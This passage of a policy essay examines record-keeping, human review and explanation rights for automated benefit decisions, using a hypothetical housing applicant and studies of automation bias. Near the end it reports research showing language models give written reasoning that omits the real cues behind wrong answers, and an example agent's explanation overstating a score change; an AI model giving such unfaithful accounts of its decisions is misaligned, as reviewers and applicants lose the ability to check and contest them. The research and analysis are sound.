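The number is uncertain because the 90-day limit did not apply for more than ten of the study's twelve and a half years. The limit was part of a road code reform that took effect on 13 August 2010, according to the circular *Legge 29 luglio 2010, n.120* (Dipartimento della Pubblica Sicurezza, 2010). The news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that municipalities had 150 days before the reform, and an order by Italy's constitutional court mentions the same limit (Corte costituzionale, 1996).

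In one of the study's examples, Mannhardt and colleagues describe a fine as sent too late after a delay of 3,409, evidently in hours, or 142 days. If the police issued it before the reform, they met the deadline with about a week to spare. *Time and Activity Sequence Prediction of Business Process Instances* (2016), which analyses fines from an Italian municipality, gives yet another limit, 180 days. If each event were recorded with the version of the rule in force, analysts would not have to supply the deadline themselves.

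Mannhardt and colleagues suggest that staff confused the code for a successful appeal to a judge with the one for the prefecture. But 76 per cent of entries break the rule, so the model's rule may be wrong instead. Rozinat and van der Aalst point out that any mismatch can mean either that staff departed from a correct model or that the model is out of date, and that someone who knows the work has to decide which.

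Even the best match gives only a possible explanation of what went wrong. In one case, the police sent a 131-euro fine plus 10 euros in postal costs, and the log ends with no payment recorded. An older method produced the explanation that the driver had already paid all 141 euros when the officer created the fine, which is impossible. The newer method's explanation was that the police should have dismissed the fine instead of sending it. That is possible, but only the paper file could confirm it.

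*An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (2022), a further analysis of the log, found that 282 of the 4,043 fines with an appeal sent to the prefecture still went to debt collection. This would be lawful if the drivers had lost their appeals and then refused to pay, but a serious wrong if the prefecture had not yet decided. A reviewer would have to open the 282 cases to find out which had happened. Still, analysing the log picked these cases out from among 150,000, which no individual appeal could have done.

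### What an AI agent's trace can establish

The police process had 11 known activities. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so its log, usually called a trace, has to record more. For each action by Elena's housing agent, the city would need to keep:

- the instructions and documents the agent received, including the text and version of any rules it retrieved
- the name, version and settings of the model
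- each call to a tool, such as a register query, with the result
- each message the agent sent, and each approval by a person.

Such a trace can show that the agent queried the tax register at 10:02, received a figure of 2,100 euros, and refused Elena at 10:03 without asking for a payslip. Software can also check the trace for violations. The rule against refusing without notice works as well for an agent as for a caseworker, but the check should not require a fixed sequence of steps, because it would then flag every harmless variation.

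*XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes autonomous processes that can explain themselves. It distinguishes explanations of a single case, the process model, an AI component and the system's permitted autonomy. Elena could ask why the agent refused her, and why it may refuse anyone without a caseworker's involvement. Records of the agent's actions do not explain the second, because officials made that choice when they set the agent's frame.

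Their example is an agent that assesses companies applying to become suppliers. It gives an invented logistics firm 4.05 points out of 10, below the threshold of 5, and explains the result. The weights in the agent's instructions make it possible to check the total:

0.30 × 5 (price) + 0.25 × 4 (timeline) + 0.25 × 3 (compliance) + 0.20 × 4 (reputation) = 4.05.

The explanation also states that adding the missing compliance documents would raise the score to 6.3. But even a perfect 10 for compliance would add only 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 points, for a total of 5.80. A reviewer with the trace could find this error by redoing the arithmetic, but a firm that received only the explanation could not. The explanation also names two analytical techniques as its basis, and a record of tool calls would show whether the agent had run them.

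No trace would show why the model gave compliance a 3 rather than a 5. The record includes the text a model writes about its own reasoning, but that text may not match the real basis of the decision. Fettke and colleagues list 14 open challenges, including telling causes from correlations and explaining why something did not happen. Elena's main question, why nobody asked her for a payslip, is of the second kind. Their paper presents a concept and one illustration, but no test with users or auditors.

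A reviewer could learn more by running the agent again. If it refused Elena in 90 of 100 runs with the February figure and in 2 of 100 with a current one, the old figure would be the likely explanation. Because the same input can produce different results, this would be evidence about the agent's general behaviour, not proof of what happened in the original run. Rerunning the agent also requires the same model, and a supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time a tribunal hears the case. The city's contract would have to guarantee access to old versions for at least as long as people can appeal.

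### What the log leaves out

A log contains only what its designers decided to record. Rozinat and van der Aalst give a telephone call as an example of a step that goes unrecorded. If Elena rang the office to report that her job had ended and the clerk did not write it down, the log would support the office's claim that she never told anyone.

Analysts then remove incomplete cases as well. At the Dutch town hall, Rozinat and van der Aalst excluded every case that lacked the first step or one of the permitted last steps. This is sensible for measuring how well a process runs, but it could also remove applications that the workflow engine stopped processing halfway, and those applicants may never have received a decision.

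Agencies can reduce the gaps by starting from the legal rule and working out which events would prove a violation. Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa, whose fares rose by up to 30 per cent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline of wrongdoing but did not accept that an algorithm was responsible. One rule derived from the case is that cheap seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale. To check this, the airline has to log when each price tier sold out and when the next one opened. Similarly, to check that applicants received their right to a hearing, the housing office has to record what evidence it disclosed, when it did so, and what the applicant replied, including by telephone.

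The office also controls the log that others will use to judge it. The system should therefore record administrators' changes as separate entries and prevent anyone from deleting earlier ones.

### Who is watched, and who gets to see

Detailed records also expose people, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that record-keeping can turn into surveillance. The data behind *Event Graph of BPI Challenge 2015* (2021) cover about four years of building permit applications in five Dutch municipalities. They include information on objections and on the "resource", the field's term for whoever carried out a step. A manager could use similar data to rank employees by speed or by how often they depart from the model.

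That could seriously harm applicants. Mannhardt and colleagues note that conformance checking can reveal undesirable workarounds by staff, but a caseworker also uses a workaround when she breaks the routing rules to send Elena's file to a colleague for a hardship assessment. If doing this lowers the caseworker's score each time, she will probably stop. The office could replace names with codes in routine analysis and let a reviewer identify the caseworker only when investigating a particular decision.

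Applicants also have reason to worry about their data. A log detailed enough for a tribunal contains a household's income, rent, illnesses and explanations, and the same office may want to train its next risk model on them. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that thorough records can conflict with data protection. Where an agency cannot keep such records, they suggest rerunning the decision under observation, which would reveal some but not all violations.

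Agencies should not delete all their records early, because doing so can favour the agency. Robodebt demanded repayment of benefits from years for which many people no longer had payslips. A fair minimum would be to require an agency to keep its records of a decision for as long as it can reclaim money under that decision, and to drop the claim if it deletes them. Access to the records for other purposes, such as training models, should require separate legal authority.

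The remaining objection is that the records may never reach the person they concern. Reviewability mainly serves courts, regulators and auditors, and Cobbe and colleagues recognise that too much information can defeat the purpose of reviewability. Elena could use the three lines about her own case, especially the one that reads "as of February", but she could do little with a database of 100,000 events or a trace that runs to hundreds of pages.

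An agency can also act on its records before anyone complains. The Italian police had a database showing the dates of each fine and notice and who had paid. They could have used the deadline in force at the time to identify late notices, then refunded the drivers who had paid.

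## Human review before a decision takes effect

Records help an authority repair a mistake after it has harmed someone, but an official who checks the case before the authority acts could prevent that harm. Many laws allow automation only if there is such an official. In Elena's case, that official is the caseworker who signs the refusal. How well she protects Elena depends on what her screen shows, how long she has for each file and what happens if she disagrees with the system.

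### What the reviewer receives

Suppose the caseworker opens the file and finds a completed refusal, an income of 2,100 euros and a button marked "approve". She can only check that 2,100 is more than 1,800. If the screen also showed the 1,500 euros Elena stated and the date of the register's figure, she would notice the conflict within seconds. Resolving it takes longer, because she has to ask for a payslip and wait for it. She can't do that if the office expects her to finish every file in one sitting.

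The time a reviewer can spend on each file depends mostly on staffing. Reviewing 10,000 files for two minutes each takes 333 hours, or about ten weeks' work for one person. At 20 minutes each, it takes 3,333 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. Two minutes may be enough to spot a contradiction on a well-designed screen, but not to read a lease and phone the applicant.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a more useful screen with officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The screen showed the claimant's application and the former employer's reply. Below them, a language model suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions, which the official could rewrite, delete or add to. The model did not propose a decision. In Elena's case, it might have suggested asking whether she still had both jobs.

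A reviewer who receives only a summary is less able to check a decision. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) examined case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. Language models could trace themes through a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the agency's goals for the family, especially in complex cases. If a summary leaves out an important note, the reviewer has no reason to look for it.

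An office also cannot rely on the software to choose which files need human review, because most systems cannot detect their own limits well enough. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists as a myth the belief that systems reliably hand unusual situations over to people.

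Disagreeing with the system can also take much more work than agreeing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who override a child-welfare risk score may need a written justification and a supervisor's approval. In Elena's office, approving the refusal might take one click, while overturning it takes a form, a signature and ten minutes that count against the caseworker's daily target. If the override changes the decision but not the income on file, the program will refuse Elena again the next time it runs.

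### What the law counts as meaningful

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This rule took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on it in March. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria for the reviewer, who should:

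- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The caseworker who signs a completed refusal after checking one sum would probably fail to meet the criteria, because she has not considered how old the income figure is. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

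In Britain, a decision that fails the test for human involvement can still be lawful, but safeguards then apply, such as the right to ask for human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes intervention from involvement because intervention comes after the decision. In the EU, a decision that fails the test may breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

The GDPR does not define meaningful involvement, so regulators have tried to. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority issued guidance requiring reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use (Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). Elena's caseworker would therefore need to be able to consider a job that ended in the spring, even though the program has no field for it. In a checklist for the EU's own institutions,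 EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and allows lighter checks elsewhere.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

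These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. National Law Review reports the change, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms it.

Both regimes may exclude the program that refused Elena. The AI Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 14 could cover her risk score but not the income test. The ICO's draft says that a decision involves evaluating personal information, not just applying a rule a person has already set. Its example is a shop's system that rejects certain payment cards, where much less is at stake than in the refusal of a housing allowance. An office that reserved careful review for learned models would leave errors in simple rule-based programs unchecked.

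### Experiments with officials and caseworkers

These tests specify the conditions for a review, but not how many errors it must catch. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this bias persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

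Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, which had 605 and 904 participants, the algorithm group was not significantly more likely to follow the prediction than the expert group.

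The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whatever the source of the prediction. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent national scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. In another experiment, 124 police officers tended to trust algorithmic advice when it confirmed what they already thought, but did not defer to it in general.

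Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert, so participants who accepted bad advice equally often from both would show no automation bias. This makes the result less reassuring for Elena, who needs to know whether the caseworker would notice a wrong refusal.

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that between 53 and 100 per cent were correct.

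Advice helped on average. The control group got 49 per cent of answers right, and caseworkers with the best chatbots got 76 per cent. On 35 questions that the researchers analysed separately, caseworkers got 38 per cent right without advice but only 18.5 per cent with a wrong suggestion. On the easy questions in that set, accuracy fell from 75 to 29.7 per cent, which means many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would have got right alone. That figure is less certain because there were only four easy questions.

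The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they answered only 65 per cent of hard questions correctly. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They typically spent 37 seconds on a question, compared with 38 in the control group, so they evidently did not use the advice to free up time for checking. The caseworkers were advisers taking a test, not officials deciding claims, and they had agreed not to look anything up. An official with the regulation open might do better.

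In the Colorado trial, eight officials drafted follow-up questions for real past claims, using the AI tool in some weeks and not in others. Across 788 drafts, the tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant. Quality reviewers who did not know which drafts had been written with the tool saw no clear improvement. All eight officials still called the tool useful, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that it worked.

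### What happens to 10,000 cases

Suppose a city's system recommends refusing 10,000 applications, and 2,000 of the recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers review all 10,000 and overturn 15 per cent of the wrong ones. This corrects 300 of the errors, and officials sign the other 1,700 wrong refusals.

The 15 per cent is an assumption. The table replaces it with the rates Gosciak and colleagues measured and counts each correct answer as a caught error.

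| Condition | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed rate** | 15% | 300 | 1,700 |
| **Wrong advice, hard questions** | 13.2% | 264 | 1,736 |
| **Wrong advice, all questions** | 18.5% | 370 | 1,630 |
| **Wrong advice, easy questions** | 29.7% | 594 | 1,406 |
| **No advice, all questions** | 38% | 760 | 1,240 |
| **No advice, easy questions** | 75% | 1,500 | 500 |

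Reviewers may also overturn recommendations that were right. Let *W* be the number of wrong recommendations and *R* the number of right ones. Reviewers overturn a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. The number of errors after review is

*W*(1 − *c*) + *Rf*.

Review reduces the number of errors only if caseworkers overturn more wrong refusals than correct ones. If they overturn a share *c* of the *W* wrong refusals and a share *f* of the *R* correct ones, *f* must be less than *cW*/*R*. In the city, that limit is 0.15 × 2,000/8,000, or 3.75 per cent. If caseworkers overturn more than 300 of the 8,000 correct refusals, they add more errors than they remove.

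Caseworkers in the experiment did much worse than that. On the same 35 questions, they gave a wrong answer 27.1 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct. At that rate, the city's reviewers would add 2,168 errors to the 1,630 they miss, for a total of 3,798. This total is not a forecast, because the experiment's task of choosing among four or five answers is harder than approving or overturning a refusal. The two kinds of error also differ in harm, since a mistaken payment costs the city 125 euros a month and a mistaken refusal may lead to a tenant losing her home.

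The quality of the recommendations matters more than the diligence of the reviewers. If the city doubled the share of wrong refusals that caseworkers catch to 30 per cent, they would still miss 1,400. If it instead halved the number of wrong recommendations and caseworkers caught the same share as before, they would miss 850. At the 61 per cent error rate of HMRC's Child Benefit rollout, 6,100 of the 10,000 recommendations would be wrong, and reviewers who caught 15 per cent of them would miss 5,185.

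### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Green argues that policies requiring human review can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require meaningful human input. In his reading of the research, people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, typically to detain them. Explanations did not solve the problem, and sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

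If review does not work, he continues, requiring it gives a false sense of security. An agency can promote a system as more accurate than its staff, then answer criticism by pointing out that staff make the final decision. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

Blame then falls on the person nearest the decision. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although by his account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. In Elena's city, the housing director could similarly tell the council that a caseworker had approved every refusal, although the director had chosen the register, the screen and the daily target.

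*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), however, found that staff who screen reports of child maltreatment with the help of a risk score were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this finding. Screening calls is these workers' regular job, and they have information about the family besides the score, so they may be better placed to notice an error than a caseworker who sees only a completed form.

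Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nothing in the file can prove wrong on the day of the decision. Reviewers should be better at catching factual errors, such as an income figure that a payslip can disprove, if they can get the evidence and have time to read it. The poor results on easy questions in Los Angeles are a reason not to assume this.

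Another argument for human review is that people can judge exceptional hardship as well as catch errors. But that is a reason for the caseworker to assess hardship herself from the beginning, rather than to approve a refusal from a program that never considered it.

Green would still allow human review, but he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed form of review works, and let the public scrutinise both before the system starts. This seems right for any agency that cites its reviewers as the reason a system is safe. The agency should know what share of errors they catch, and if it doesn't, it should judge the system as if it had no human review.

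### Designing the review step

One remedy for over-reliance is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the system's answer. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of algorithmic advice. The Los Angeles figures support this, since caseworkers who saw no suggestion did twice as well as those who saw a wrong one on the same questions. But they did worse than those who saw a correct one, so the reviewer should see the system's answer afterwards and explain any difference. Hiding the answer would not have helped Elena if the only income on the screen was still 2,100 euros. The caseworker also needs the form and the dated register entry. Reviewing this way takes about as long as deciding the case from scratch, so an office might reserve it for refusals.

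An office can test whether review works by slipping invented files with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons onto baggage scans. If reviewers caught 15 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 9 and 23 per cent. That is precise enough to show the council that review is failing, but ten files per person would be far too few to rank individual caseworkers. The errors must resemble real ones, such as outdated registers and unread attachments, and the office must remove the files before anyone sends a letter. None of the studies described here tried this in a benefits office.

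The evidence for giving reviewers more time is indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research that links time pressure and complex tasks with greater reliance on decision software. In the Colorado trial, quality reviewers preferred the questions officials wrote without AI to those the agency had originally sent, by 56 per cent to 26. Having no backlog to clear may have helped the officials, but Magesh and colleagues point out that the participants may also have been unusually skilled or taken more care because they were in a study. An agency could test whether more time helps by randomly assigning files two, ten or 20 minutes of review and comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch.

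Regulators have long wanted reviewers to be free to depart from the output. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for doing so (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019)), and the EDPS takes the same view, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). The experiments described above did not vary the penalty, so its effect remains unmeasured. Even with this protection, someone should still answer for the result, because *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias. The office could require a one-line reason for agreeing or disagreeing, and stop counting overturned refusals against the caseworker's target.

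Publishing override rates is the cheapest of these ideas and the easiest to misread. A rate near zero is a warning sign, and the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree without showing that they have assessed the case. But a higher rate is little evidence that review reduces errors. Suppose two cities each receive the 10,000 recommendations and overturn 700, a rate of 7 per cent. In the first, caseworkers overturn 300 wrong refusals and 400 right ones, which leaves 2,100 errors, 100 more than with no review. In the second, all 700 were wrong, and 1,300 errors remain. The override rate is therefore informative only when published with the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught.

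Agencies can test different kinds of review during normal work. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in child protection in which staff saw an algorithm's risk scores for some households and not for others. A housing office could randomly assign refusals either to ordinary review or to review in which the caseworker decides before seeing the system's answer. An official would still look at every applicant's case, and by planting errors in both groups, the office could learn which method catches more of them.

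## Notice and reasons for the person affected

If the caseworker misses the outdated income figure and signs the refusal, Elena is the next person who could notice it. She knows when her second job ended, but that helps her only if the letter states which income figure the city used.

### What the letter should contain

An office can tell an applicant that it used software, how the software works in general, why her case came out as it did, and what would change the result. The table compares a typical inadequate letter with a one-page letter that covers all four points.

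| Information | Typical letter | Better letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of software** | "We have processed your application digitally." | "A computer program checked your application and prepared this refusal. A caseworker signed it." |
| **How it works in general** | "Our system applies the Housing Regulation." | "The program compares your monthly income in the tax register with the limit of 1,800 euros. It also checks whether your rent is more than 30 per cent of your income." |
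| **Reasons in this case** | "You do not meet the conditions for an allowance." | "The tax register shows an income of 2,100 euros, as of February. You stated 1,500 euros. We used the register's figure, which is over the limit." |
| **What would change the result** | Nothing | "If your income is now 1,500 euros, you are entitled to 125 euros a month. Please send a recent payslip or proof that a job has ended by 30 June. You can also ask for a payment because of exceptional hardship." |

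Elena might conclude from the typical letter that she had misunderstood the income limit. A full description of the program on the city's website would not help her, because it would not include the 2,100 euros or the month. Ideally, the office would send the better text as a proposed refusal, so that she could correct the figure before losing any money.

The last row needs care because Elena's risk score of 0.81 would still block the payment after she sent her payslip. The office has to rerun the whole workflow with the new income before it promises her 125 euros.

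The office would then also have to explain the score. Suppose the model would have given Elena 0.75 if she had not moved recently, and 0.68 if she had had one employer instead of two. Only the second score is below the 0.70 threshold, so the office could truthfully write that it would have paid her if she had had one employer. But she can't change her work history, and she still wouldn't know why having two employers is a reason to delay anyone's rent money.

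### Describing a decision and justifying it

In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) distinguish descriptive explanations, which cover how a system reached its result, from normative ones, which justify the decision and the use of the system. The sentence about employers would be a descriptive explanation. The researchers base the distinction on interviews with 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, from European universities and public institutions. Each expert sorted 40 cards that named ways of explaining or contesting a decision. The experts also discussed a fraud-detection algorithm used by the French family benefits agency, from the viewpoints of the agency and of a fictional recipient whom the algorithm had flagged, and finally explored a map of the academic literature.

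The experts largely agreed that explaining decisions and letting people contest them serve the same goals, such as reducing the agency's information advantage. One pointed out that a description does not establish that a decision "is correct, accurate, and legit". The experts also said that explanations achieve little in some situations, such as when a system disproportionately selects vulnerable people or when recipients cannot find a way to complain without help.

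The study is useful for learning how specialists understand these terms, although their understanding varied and some had never come across the word "contestability". It doesn't show what recipients need, because the researchers found participants partly through their own networks and the only welfare recipient in the study was fictional. The city could still use the distinction as a test. Someone in the housing office would have to complete the sentence "We delay payments to tenants with two employers because …", and if nobody could do so convincingly, the city should remove that factor from the model.

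### Technological due process

In the United States, the right to reasons comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an agency must give welfare recipients notice with reasons, and a hearing, before it ends their benefits. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, examines how software affects such rights. One of its main examples is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules.

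A recipient in Colorado who was told only that she was ineligible could not tell whether the agency had a fact about her wrong or was applying an incorrect rule to everyone. Citron therefore wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, which would let the agency include them in its notice. She also wanted officials who hear appeals to explain in detail how much they had relied on the computer's output.

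American courts weigh the cost of an extra procedure against the person's interest and the risk of error. Citron argued that this calculation should include everyone who benefits when a hearing exposes a fault in the software. In Elena's city, paying an expert 5,000 euros to examine the program looks excessive for one allowance worth 1,500 euros a year, but if the same fault affects 200 tenants, 300,000 euros a year is at stake.

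### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The case concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

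A credit agency assessed a woman for a phone company and found her not creditworthy. It told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but it also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough information. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had met its obligation, even though the agency had supplied nothing more. When the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025, the woman had been waiting for more than five years.

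The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency therefore had to explain why its real assessment differed from the score it had sent her. She also had to be able to understand which of her data it had used, however complex the system was.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving her much more, including the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that, for profiling like this, telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

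Such an explanation is easy to read but hard to check. If the agency had told the customer that she would have passed with five more years at the same address, she could not have verified it. The expert's list of other scores might have let her do so, but it would have exposed data about other people. Elena is better placed because her refusal depends on a single fact that she can disprove herself. The Court treats access to that fact as a separate right under Article 15, which lets people check that the data about them are correct.

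The right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It may not apply if a caseworker is meaningfully involved, although the SCHUFA ruling could still mean that it covers Elena's risk score. She also has to request the explanation of her case, and the typical letter gives her little reason to suspect there is anything to ask about.

### What French authorities must disclose

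French administrative law covers more decisions, because it applies whenever an authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm, even if an official makes the decision. The decision must mention the algorithm, its purpose and the right to find out more. On request, the authority must then explain in intelligible form:

- how, and how far, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
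- its parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to that person's situation
- the operations it performed.

Since July 2020, a fully automated decision by a French authority has been void if it lacks the initial notice. This gives authorities a strong incentive to include the notice, but not to explain the decision well later.

The list would be useful to Elena, because the second item would show that her income figure came from the tax register. It would be less useful to someone with a high risk score, because the law does not require the authority to work out what would have changed the result. That person would have to work it out from the weights.

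### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right that does not depend on whether the decision was solely automated. The European Commission's *Article 86* reproduces the current text. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. They can demand these from the organisation that used the system. The right applies under four conditions:

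- The system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure.
- The organisation made the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out Annex III with the latest amendments. The annex includes AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 86 therefore probably covers Elena's risk score, even though a caseworker signs the refusal. Article 86 and the Act's oversight duties probably don't cover the rule-based income test, where the error in her case lies.

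Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU and national law can make exceptions to it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 does not apply if the person already has a right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 is therefore mainly useful to benefit claimants when an official takes a real part in the decision.

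Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) published postpone only the first three sections of Chapter III for Annex III systems, until 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But a claimant who relies on it now could meet two objections:

- The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. An authority could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, and the amendments do not settle the point.
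- If a system was already in use before that date, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their older systems into line.

The city could thus refuse to explain its present risk model for almost four more years, unless the GDPR or national law required it to. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, but this duty has also been postponed. Until it takes effect, people may have a right to ask about a system that the Act does not require anyone to tell them about.

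BEUC wants guidelines that encourage organisations to explain their decisions without being asked. It also proposes that an organisation should have to justify, within a short period, refusing an explanation it considers unnecessary. Unrequested explanations would matter most for benefits decisions, because people who have just lost their income have little time to find out which regulation to cite. They would also cost little, since the office has to send a letter anyway.

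### Do explanations help people find errors?

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) reports two experiments by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen on how transparency affects trust. Participants read about either a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Descriptions differed in whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the authority explained its result. Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, and part of the effect extended to the official who made the decision. The results differed between the two scenarios, so an office cannot assume that an explanation that reassures visa applicants will also reassure people suspected of fraud.

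An explanation for someone like Elena is better judged by how many errors it helps people find than by how much it makes them trust the decision. The decision to refuse her is wrong, so a letter that made her trust it more would harm her.

In a series of experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's factors and weights, while others saw only its estimate. Those who saw how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

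Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Their 731 participants solved mazes with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. The two findings are compatible, because a marked path through a maze is easier to check than a table of weights.

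By this standard, "2,100 euros, as of February" is an excellent explanation for Elena because she can check it from memory, while a list of the factors in her risk score is a poor one. But participants in both studies were using a model's advice to do a task, not receiving a decision about their own lives. Elena has a stronger motive to look for errors than they did, and she knows things about her case that no participant could have known about an apartment or a maze.

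The city could test its letters by giving volunteers the details of an invented household and a letter refusing that household an allowance, with a factual error in half of the letters. It would then count how many volunteers found the error and how many objected to a correct refusal. If a letter led everyone to object, every wrong refusal would be challenged, but the letter would not help people tell right decisions from wrong ones.

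### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a clear, polite letter in Elena's first language within seconds, but the reasons it gives may sound right without being the real basis of the decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the correct answer was always the first option. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

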